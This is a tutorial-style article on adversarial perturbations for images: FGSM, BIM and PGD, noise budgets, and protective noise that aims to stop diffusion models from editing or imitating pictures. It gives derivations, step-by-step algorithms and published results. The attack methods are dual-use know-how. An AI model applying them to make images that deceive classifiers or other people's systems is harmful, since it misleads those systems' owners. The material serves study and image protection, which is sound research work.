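# Signed gradient steps under a noise budget: FGSM, PGD and protective noise for images

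## Pixel values, gradients and the limit on each pixel

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by the equivalent of one brightness level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, then classified the picture as a gibbon with high confidence. The altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person.

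The array of small changes is a perturbation, written δ. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value by the same small amount in the direction that would. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Its best-known successor, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step many times and keeps the total change under a fixed limit. Researchers devised both methods to study classifiers and later applied them to image generators, so that the owner of a picture could add noise before publishing it and make it hard for others to edit or imitate.

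### Pictures, losses and gradients

A colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format, each number is an integer from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). A picture of 512 × 512 pixels therefore has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 pixel values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the picture as a single list of numbers, x, rescaled so that each lies between 0 and 1. A network is a function that takes this list and returns an output, such as a probability for each possible label.

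A loss function turns the output into a single number that is large when the output is bad. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If the correct label is "panda" and the network gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

The loss depends on both the picture and the network's weights θ, the millions of adjustable numbers inside the network. Training holds the pictures fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Each weight has one entry in this gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with other pictures.

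An attack keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image instead. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel value. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works backwards from the loss through the network's layers, and continuing it past the first layer gives the gradient for the pixels. This takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step on the same image.

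Write g for this input gradient. For small changes,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

If the gradient entry for one pixel value is 0.02 per brightness level, raising that value by three levels adds about 0.06 to the loss. This is an approximation because a neural network's loss curves, so the gradient changes as the picture changes. An estimate that is good for a change of one level may be poor for a change of sixteen.

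### Adversarial examples and access to the network

Before the panda picture, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for a picture that a network misclassifies after a hardly perceptible change. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Random noise is far less effective. When handwritten digits were covered in noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly, while computed changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

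*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) later broadened the term "adversarial example" to cover any imperceptible perturbation that manipulates a vision model's behaviour. This definition includes perturbations aimed at image generators, which don't assign labels. An adversarial example is targeted if its maker wants one particular output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do.

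Computing an input gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the target network's architecture and weights. An attacker without that access can instead compute gradients on a different network, called a surrogate model. The attack then depends on transfer, which means that a perturbation computed on the surrogate also has to work on the target.

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between small networks for handwritten digits. Perturbations computed for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units made a second network, with two layers of 100 units, misclassify 20.3% of the pictures. Perturbations computed for the second network made the first misclassify only 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network, so the transferred errors depended on more than the size of the perturbation, though they were much less frequent than in a white-box attack. Perturbations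 also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to one training set.

### Three ways to measure a perturbation

The literature mainly defines "small" using norms, which reduce a list of changes to one number. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change. Here are the three norms for a picture with only three pixel values, with changes measured in brightness levels.

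| Perturbation δ | L1 norm | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (4, −4, 4) | 12 | 6.9 | 4 |
| (0, 12, 0) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The second and third perturbations have the same L1 norm, but the second spreads the change thinly while the third puts it all into a single value. A limit of 4 on the L-infinity norm allows the first two and rules out the third. Carlini and Wagner describe such a limit as a separate budget for each pixel, with no restriction on how many pixels can change. The noise budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value.

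Goodfellow and colleagues chose this norm because an 8-bit file discards all detail finer than one level, so a classifier should give the same answer when every pixel value changes by less than that. Classifiers can fail even close to this threshold. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a later Google classifier, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. File precision does not justify the budgets of 8 or 16 levels that are common in work on protective noise. Those budgets rely on the looser claim that people will not notice the changes, or will not mind them.

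No norm is a very good measure of what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede for all the distances they use. Some protection tools avoid norms for this reason. Glaze, a program that artists use against imitation of their style, limits a distance called LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce in a neural network. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Glaze treats that limit as a soft penalty, so no pixel value has a hard cap. Glaze's settings do not translate into a value of ε.

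### The constrained problem

With a loss and a budget in hand, the attack becomes an optimisation problem:

choose δ to maximise L(x + δ), subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i.

The first condition is the noise budget. The second keeps each pixel of the result between zero and the maximum brightness, because an image file cannot store values outside that range. An attacker who wants a particular output works under the same conditions but instead minimises a loss that measures the distance from that output.

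For a picture with three pixel values, the allowed set is a cube with the original picture at its centre and sides of length 2ε. (An L2 limit would give a ball, and an L1 limit an octahedron.) The validity condition may cut off part of the cube. For example, a pixel value of 250 with a budget of eight levels can fall to 242 but can rise only to 255. What remains is still a box, because both conditions apply to each value separately. Real pictures have hundreds of thousands of dimensions, but the shape is the same. How far one value moves does not affect how far any other may move, so changing every pixel value by the full ε uses no more of the budget than changing one by that amount.

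Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this problem inside the problem of training a network that can withstand it:

min over θ of the average, over training pictures, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attack and moves the picture, using the input gradient. The outer minimisation is training and moves the weights, using the gradient with respect to θ. The inner problem has many separate local maxima, and gradient methods come with no guarantee of finding the highest. An attack that fails is therefore weak evidence that no successful perturbation exists.

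In *SPIN*, a method for protecting pictures against AI editors, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still impose the same two conditions on δ and keep every weight of the editor frozen. They replace the loss with one that measures how far the predicted edit of the protected picture departs from the edit of the clean one.

### Brightness levels and pixel scales

A budget of 8/255 means eight brightness levels only if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Code for diffusion models often rescales them to run from −1 to 1. That range is twice as wide, so one level is 2/255 and a budget of eight levels becomes 16/255.

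*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the wider scale, with a budget of 16/255 and a step size of 0.005. The step size is the distance each pixel value moves in one update. In brightness levels, the budget is 8 and the step is 0.005 × 127.5, or about 0.64. The step can be smaller than one level because the algorithm computes with fractions, and software rounds to whole levels only when it saves the file.

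| Number in the paper | Levels if values run from 0 to 1 | Levels if values run from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.64 |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 6.4 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 8 |

In the panda example, Goodfellow and colleagues give ε as 0.007, which they explain equals one level after GoogLeNet converts the picture to real numbers. A reader who assumes a 0-to-1 scale would take it for almost two levels. Salman and colleagues list a budget of 16/255 with a step of 2/255, and their budget can be compared with the 16/255 of Yang and colleagues only once both are on the same scale.

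*Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) protects photographs of faces with a budget of 0.05, which is also ambiguous, since it could mean 6.4 or 12.75 levels. The reported picture quality corresponds to a typical change of about 4.8 levels per value, which is three quarters of the smaller limit but little more than a third of the larger. Repeated signed steps tend to push values towards the limit, so 6.4 levels is more likely. Quoting budgets in levels out of 255 avoids the problem, because 8/255 then always means eight levels.

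### Latent diffusion models

Most protective noise targets latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, and the openly available Stable Diffusion models made it popular. A latent diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise step by step, and it works on a compressed version of the picture to save computation.

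An encoder E converts the picture x into a smaller array, the latent z₀ = E(x). With a downsampling factor of 8, a 512 × 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid. A decoder converts latents back into pictures.

The denoising network works between the two. For each training example, the training program picks a random timestep t from 1 to T, draws random Gaussian noise n, and mixes it into the latent:

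zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n,

where aₜ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. At small t the latent is slightly grainy, and at large t almost nothing but noise is left. The network receives zₜ, the timestep and usually a text prompt c, and predicts the noise. The denoising loss is its average squared error:

L = average over t and n of ‖n − n_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖².

The papers use ε for the added noise and often for the noise budget too. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes some of the predicted noise at each step, and decodes the final latent. To edit a picture, it starts from a noisy latent of that picture or takes the picture's latent as an extra input.

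Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model and one of the two editors that Gu and colleagues test, instead mixes the latent and noise along a straight line and predicts a velocity, the direction from the clean latent to the noise. In either design, the gradient of the loss can pass back through the denoising network and the encoder to the pixels, so the constrained problem is the same except for L.

### The protector and the misuser

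In research on classifiers, the attacker computes δ and the defender owns the network. Protective noise uses the same attack algorithm, but the protector runs it, either as the picture's owner or on the owner's behalf. The network is run by the misuser, who edits the picture or trains on it without permission. In Van Le and colleagues' setting, a person keeps the original photographs private and publishes only the perturbed ones. The misuser gathers a few of these and fine-tunes an image generator on them, continuing its training until it can produce new pictures of that person.

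The protector must fix δ before the picture is public, and the misuser can then choose the model, the prompt and the random noise. Gu and colleagues reproduce this in their tests by computing δ with one editing instruction and then trying others with fresh random noise. If the misuser uses the same public model as the protector, the protector has white-box access and can compute the right gradients. Otherwise, the protector's model is only a surrogate. Van Le and colleagues argued in 2023 that the protector could realistically match the misuser's setup, because Stable Diffusion was then the only large open generator and people tended to keep the default prompts. Salman and colleagues expected no perturbation to transfer perfectly to later models, and proposed that the companies building generators should guarantee that existing protection keeps working.

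Editing and fine-tuning also pose different problems for the protector. An editing model's weights are frozen, so the protector can compute gradients on the same network that the misuser will run. Fine-tuning changes the weights in response to the protected pictures, so the network that the noise has to disrupt does not yet exist when the protector computes the noise.

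## One signed step: the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples with a slow search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. As Carlini and Wagner write out the method, it minimises a sum of two costs:

c · ‖δ‖₂² + L_target(x + δ), with every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 norm of the perturbation, and L_target is the loss for the wrong label, which is low when the network gives that label. The constant c sets how much distortion counts in the sum. If c is too high, the picture hardly changes and keeps its correct label, and if c is too low, the change is larger than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. Each run needs many gradients and uses a single value of c, so finding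 a good value takes repeated runs.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed the L-BFGS search against FGSM on a laptop. On four small networks for handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, L-BFGS took from more than 2 seconds to more than 50 seconds per picture. FGSM took between 10 and 180 milliseconds, and was at least 140 times faster on every network. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted that speed so that they could use adversarial examples as extra training pictures. A network needs new examples as its weights change, and L-BFGS was too slow to supply them.

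### Deriving the step

FGSM starts from a fixed budget ε and a single gradient g, and picks the perturbation that should raise the loss most. The linear estimate of the rise in loss is g·δ, the sum of each gradient entry times its change, so the problem becomes:

maximise g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ, subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Nothing in the sum or in the limits ties one pixel value to another, so each term has its own separate solution. If gᵢ is positive, gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is largest at δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. (If gᵢ is zero, no choice makes a difference, and the sign function leaves the value alone.) Putting the terms together gives the signed step and its estimated gain:

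δ = ε · sign(g), which adds ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁ to the loss.

The sizes of the gradient entries affect the gain, through the L1 norm, but have no effect on the step.

The step can push some pixel values below 0 or above maximum brightness, and the program clips these to the nearest limit. The clipped result is still optimal for the linear approximation, because each pixel's linear term reaches its maximum at one end of its allowed interval. An attacker who wants a particular label computes the gradient of L_target and subtracts the signed step instead of adding it. The derivation only requires the loss to have a gradient, so the same formula works for losses that don't involve labels.

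An L2 limit leads to a different step. If the condition is ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r, all pixel values draw on one shared allowance, and the best use of it is to give each value a share in proportion to its gradient entry:

δ = r · g/‖g‖₂, which adds r‖g‖₂ to the loss.

So the direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures the length of a step. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, give the same pair of results for training, where the steps change the weights to reduce the loss. They also trace signed updates to RPROP, a training algorithm from 1993, long before FGSM, and show that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, reduces to signed steps when its running averages are switched off.

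### A worked example

The example is a picture with three pixel values, a gradient of (0.5, −0.02, 0.1) and a budget of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, or just under eight brightness levels in an 8-bit image. The right-hand columns show the alternative, which is the gradient scaled down so that its largest entry equals the budget.

| Gradient entry | Signed step | Gain | Scaled gradient | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
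| 0.5 | +0.03 | 0.0150 | +0.03 | 0.0150 |
| −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.0006 | −0.0012 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | +0.03 | 0.0030 | +0.006 | 0.0006 |
| Total | | 0.0186 | | 0.0156 |

The signed step gains 19% more. Both steps change the first pixel value by the same amount, so the difference comes from the other two, where the scaled gradient leaves most of the budget unused.

Under an L2 limit, the ranking reverses and a step along the gradient gains more than the signed step. The signed step has an L2 length of 0.052, and a step of that length along the gradient would gain 0.0265. However, that gradient step would move the first pixel value by 0.051, which is over the budget of 0.03.

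### Why many small changes add up

The signed step's advantage over random noise grows with the number of pixel values. If a coin toss decides whether each value moves up or down by ε, helpful and harmful changes cancel on average, so the expected gain is zero. A single draw typically has a gain of about ε‖g‖₂ in size, with the wrong sign half the time. The signed step's gain is therefore larger than that of a typical random draw by a factor of ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. In the three-value example, this factor is only 1.2.

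For a 512 × 512 colour picture, n is 786,432. If the gradient entries follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, their average size is √(2/π) · s, or about 0.8s. That makes ‖g‖₁ about 0.8ns, while ‖g‖₂ is about s√n. The factor is then

√(2n/π) ≈ 708.

For a 28 × 28 greyscale digit, with 784 values, it is about 22. These figures depend on the Gaussian assumption, which real gradients may not satisfy. The factor can range from 1, when only one entry of the gradient is nonzero, to √n, when all entries have the same magnitude. For the larger image, √n is 887. If 99% of that image's gradient entries were zero and the rest Gaussian, the factor would be about 71.

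Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point with a linear model. If its n weights have an average size of m, the signed step changes its output by εmn. This change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, although no input moves by more than ε. In the large colour picture, suppose that changing one pixel value by one level alters the loss by 0.00001 on average. Changing every value by one level in the direction that raises the loss adds about 7.9, by the linear estimate. Cross-entropy loss rises by less than that, 4.5, when the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

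### The first experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the step on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 photographs in ten categories. Their networks included a softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers and turns linear scores into probabilities, and maxout networks, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Classifier | Pictures | ε | Error after one signed step | Average confidence |
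|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST budget is 64 brightness levels, a change anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that each pixel of a digit is essentially ink or no ink, and that people still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget doesn't convert directly into levels, because they had rescaled the photographs to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Neither test is comparable with the one-level change to the panda.

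For logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single linear score, the signed step is exactly optimal. With labels y = 1 or y = −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), where w holds the weights and b is a constant. The loss depends on the picture x only through y(w·x + b), and rises as that quantity falls. The worst perturbation is therefore δ = −εy · sign(w), which lowers the quantity by ε‖w‖₁ as long as no pixel value hits a brightness limit. The worst-case loss is then log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), which solves the inner maximization of the min–max training problem.

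Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after a signed step with ε = 0.25. The step added the same pattern to every 3 and the reverse of that pattern to every 7. To a person, the pattern does not look like anything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

They then used FGSM in training, giving equal weight to the loss on each clean picture and on its perturbed version. A maxout network's error rate on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As controls, they trained the same kind of network on digits with random noise, either ±ε on each pixel or a uniform draw between −ε and ε. These networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on FGSM digits, about the same as with no special training. Random noise has an expected dot product of zero with the gradient, so it rarely makes a training picture more difficult. The controls test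 random noise as a form of training, not how often it fools a network.

Later work was less favourable to training on FGSM pictures. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned four networks on them, the error rate on clean pictures rose every time, in one case from 11.5% to 21.2%, and some networks became easier to fool. They blamed the size of the perturbations. Their own method, DeepFool, replaces the classifier with its linear approximation, steps just far enough to cross the approximate boundary between labels, and repeats from the new point if the label hasn't changed. Its perturbations were about a third to a half the size of FGSM's in the L-infinity norm. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, which fitted the size to each picture, while FGSM used one ε per network, large enough to fool it on 90% of pictures. Still, on some datasets no value of ε let FGSM fool the network on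 every picture. Carlini and Wagner also describe FGSM as designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest perturbation.

### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. The usual guess before 2014 had been extreme nonlinearity, with small pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. Designers choose components that behave linearly because these are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for instance, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When a nearly linear function has many thousands of inputs, a signed step can change its output a lot.

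"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" treats the success of a single signed gradient step as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. The paper also traces a digit along the signed direction while varying ε. The network's scores for the ten labels changed almost piecewise linearly, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε, so adversarial examples appear to fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets. Linearity would also help explain transfer, if different networks learn roughly the same linear function from the same task. When a maxout network and a shallow softmax classifier both got a perturbed digit wrong, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. The maxout network's agreement with a radial basis function network, a much less linear design that responds only near learned reference points, was only 54.3%. FGSM raised the radial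 basis function network's error rate to 55.4%, but its average confidence in its mistakes was just 1.2%.

Some theory supports the idea. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one step along the gradient almost always flips the output of a two-layer network with random weights. As the number of inputs d grows, the output and the gradient stay roughly constant in size, while the curvature shrinks roughly as 1/√d. The function is therefore almost linear over the step, whose length is only about 1/√d of the input's. The proof covers untrained networks and a step along the raw gradient, so it makes the hypothesis plausible for the networks people use but does not establish it.

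The main objection is that linearity alone is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) recounts that critics pointed out that linear classifiers often resist attack, and that when an attack succeeds, the changes look different from those that fool deep networks. The 3-versus-7 result fits this objection better than it first appears, because the attack needed a change of 64 levels per pixel. *Feature Averaging* (2024) lists rival explanations, including that networks learn some features that help classify ordinary pictures but are not robust to small changes.

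### Testing for linearity

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the hypothesis directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it follows one linear formula until some unit switches on or off, and then follows another. Their algorithm finds every switch along a straight line between two pictures. They applied it to lines from test pictures to FGSM versions that the network misclassified, and to lines from test pictures to versions with random noise of the same size.

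Sotoudeh and Thakur found many switches along the line between a picture and its adversarial version, so the network is not linear there. They usually found more switches in the FGSM direction than in random ones. For normally trained networks in one of their comparisons, the median ratio of FGSM to random switches was 1.36, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The network is therefore typically more nonlinear in the signed direction than in a random one, though about a quarter of the FGSM lines had no more switches than the random ones.

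Counting switches between linear pieces is a harsh test, since neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope, and Goodfellow and colleagues had themselves described the scores as piecewise linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this and also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the line. The gradients differed by more than 250% on average. This is much stronger evidence than the count, because it means that FGSM's linear estimate poorly describes the function over the distance that FGSM moves.

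They also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in the picture, which may be worse for the hypothesis. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a similar result on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where two robust networks had linearity errors about a hundred times smaller than those of a normally trained one. If too much linearity caused the weakness, one would expect robust networks to be less linear. The size of the gradient probably matters more than linearity. The estimated damage is ε‖g‖₁, so a perfectly linear network with a small gradient would be hard to fool. One of the two robust ImageNet networks was made robust simply by penalising large input gradients during training.

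More recent results have revived a weaker form of the hypothesis. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) measured how the gradient changed within budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories. The gradient barely changed in random directions. It changed more in adversarial directions, where small deviations accumulated, but a linear approximation still matched the network's scores closely. These results are compatible with those of Sotoudeh and Thakur, who had found robust networks to be more linear, because Melamed and colleagues tested only robust networks. They still describe the cause of adversarial examples as debated.

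### What the step needs in order to work

The signed step can be useful even if the linearity hypothesis is false. For a loss of any shape, the true change in loss from a step δ is the average, over all points on the line from x to x + δ, of the gradient's dot product with δ. FGSM raises the loss whenever this average is positive, and it fools the classifier if the rise is large enough. The gradient can vary a great deal along the way. If it kept its direction but grew to three and a half times its original size, a difference of 250%, the step would raise the loss by more than the linear estimate.

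For the same reason, FGSM's success is weak evidence for the hypothesis. One signed step would easily fool a nearly linear network, but it would also fool a curved one whose loss keeps rising in roughly the same direction. An attacker can check whether a step worked by running the network on the result, without knowing why it worked.

Because the loss function is curved, a gradient computed at the original image becomes less reliable further from it. Increasing a pixel value may raise the loss at first but lower it later in the step, once other values have changed and its gradient entry has changed sign. FGSM cannot correct for this because it uses the whole noise budget in one step. BIM and PGD take shorter steps and compute a new gradient after each one.

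## Repeated signed steps with projection: BIM and PGD

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100, and changing it by δ levels changes the loss by 6δ − δ². The gradient at the original value is 6, so FGSM with a budget of eight levels moves the pixel to 108. The linear estimate of the gain is 48, but the true change is 48 − 64 = −16, so the loss falls. The loss peaks at δ = 3, with a gain of 9. An attacker who moves two levels at a time and computes a new gradient after each move goes to 102, then 104, then back to 102, and gains 8.

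In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared a single signed step with repeated steps on real pictures, using Inception v3 and a budget of about 16 levels. On average, the single step reached only 19% of the loss that repeated steps reached. The two perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two unrelated perturbations of a picture this size would typically score within about 0.002 of zero, so the first gradient is informative, but the better perturbation points mostly in other directions.

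### The algorithm

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats a small signed step and clips the result each time. Mądry and colleagues used the same loop a year later under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). With pixel values from 0 to 255, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ. BIM starts from the clean picture, with δ = 0. PGD usually draws each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
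2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Take a signed step by adding α · sign(g) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Clip each entry of δ to between −ε and ε.
5. Clip each pixel value of x + δ to between 0 and 255.
6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

The projection replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Because the allowed set is a box, this only requires clipping each value separately to the budget and to the valid pixel range, in either order. Targeted attacks subtract the step, as with FGSM. Every step needs its own gradient, so 20 steps take about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

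The random start is the only real difference between BIM and PGD. It moves the first gradient away from the clean picture, where the loss can curve sharply. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by using half the noise budget for random changes and the other half for one signed step. On Inception v3, this raised the error rate from 69.6% for one full-length signed step to 80.0%. Two signed steps with no random start reached 86.3%. A random start also lets an attacker run PGD on the same picture many times and keep the best result, whereas BIM would return the same perturbation every time.

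BIM is also called I-FGSM or "iterative gradient sign", and Mądry and colleagues write FGSMᵏ for k steps. They call the method "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. Carlini and Wagner used the term "projected gradient descent" in 2016 for ordinary gradient steps followed by clipping to valid pixel values, without taking the sign or imposing a noise budget. They also ran their own L2 attack from several random starting points, so restarts predate the current meaning of PGD. Many later papers use "PGD" whether or not the start is random. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind.

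### Tracing pixel values by hand

The table shows four pixel values over seven steps with ε = 8 and α = 2. In the third column of pixel values, the loss follows the curve from the opening example, so the gradient is positive below 103 and negative above it. In the other columns, the gradient stays positive.

| Step | Original 100 | Original 250 | Original 100, loss peaks at 103 | Original 100, random start at 92 |
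|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 250 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 102 | 252 | 102 | 94 |
| 2 | 104 | 254 | 104 | 96 |
| 3 | 106 | 255 | 102 | 98 |
| 4 | 108 | 255 | 104 | 100 |
| 5 | 108 | 255 | 102 | 102 |
| 6 | 108 | 255 | 104 | 104 |
| 7 | 108 | 255 | 102 | 106 |

The first value reaches its budget after four steps. Each further step takes it to 110, and clipping returns it to 108. The value of 250 would reach 256 on its third step, so clipping stops it at 255 with three levels of its budget unused.

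The value with the curved loss alternates between 102 and 104 and never lands on 103. A smaller step would get closer to the peak but take longer to cross the box. Later methods shrink the step automatically. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the behaviour of a fixed step size to save computation without weakening the attack.

The last value starts at −8 relative to the original and needs to move 16 levels to reach +8. Seven steps of 2 cover only 14, so it finishes at +6. With uniform random starts, about one pixel value in eight begins too far from the opposite limit to reach it in seven steps. The loss is small because these values fall short by at most two levels, and 20 steps would cover 40 levels, more than any value needs. BIM has less distance to cover because it starts at the original value. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of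 one level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16, enough to reach the limit with a few steps to spare.

### Stronger attacks, more fragile noise

Repetition helps most when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner picked wrong labels at random and searched for the smallest budget that produced them. One signed step succeeded for 51% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 2% of ImageNet pictures, whatever the budget, while repeated steps succeeded for 100% and 99%. When any wrong label would do, both methods fooled the ImageNet classifier every time, with an average budget of about one level.

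Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the noise would still work after the pictures were printed and photographed. They printed clean and perturbed pictures on an office printer and photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5x phone, in normal indoor lighting. Software used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photograph and crop out the pictures, which Inception v3 then classified. They chose 102 pictures at random for each combination of method and budget.

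To measure the damage, they took the pictures that the network had classified correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, and calculated the share that it classified correctly after the photograph. They call this share the destruction rate. Besides FGSM and BIM, they tested repeated steps towards the label that the network had given the lowest probability.

| Budget in levels | FGSM | BIM | Repeated steps to the least likely label |
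|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

The one-step noise survived best at every budget. At 16 levels, photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. In the digital files, the network's accuracy was 36.3% under FGSM, 28.4% under BIM and 1.0% under the least-likely-label attack. In the photographs, it was 36.4%, 49.0% and 60.0%, respectively. The samples are small (the FGSM rate at 16 levels is based on roughly fifty pictures), so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 12.5% and 40.4% is unlikely to be chance.

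Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. Their further test on pictures that each attack had made the network misclassify with at least 80% confidence supports this. At 16 levels, FGSM's destruction rate fell to 5.1%, but BIM's rose to 60.0%, even though such pictures might be expected to be the most durable. In a separate digital test on 1,000 pictures, changing brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the examples from repeated steps. Protective noise usually comes from repeated steps too, and many websites compress uploaded pictures.

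A change of network has a similar effect. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) computed noise of 16 levels on one Inception v3 network and tested it on another with the same design but different random initial weights. On the first network, the error rates were 65% for FGSM, 78% for BIM and almost 100% for the least-likely-label attack. On the second, they were 52%, 51% and 32%, the last not far above the error rate of about 22% on clean pictures. The researchers thought repeated steps might overfit to one network's weights, which later variants of the method try to correct.

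### The saddle-point problem and 100,000 restarts

Mądry and colleagues call their min–max formulation of attack and training a saddle-point problem, and trace such problems to the statistician Abraham Wald, who began working on them in the 1930s. The formulation is appealing because it covers every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented. If the worst-case loss for a picture is small enough, no allowed perturbation can change the label the model gives it.

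The worst case is hard to find among all the possible changes to a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 pixel values. Other researchers had considered this search, the inner maximisation, intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation, as FGSM does. Mądry and colleagues instead ran PGD from many random points and compared the results.

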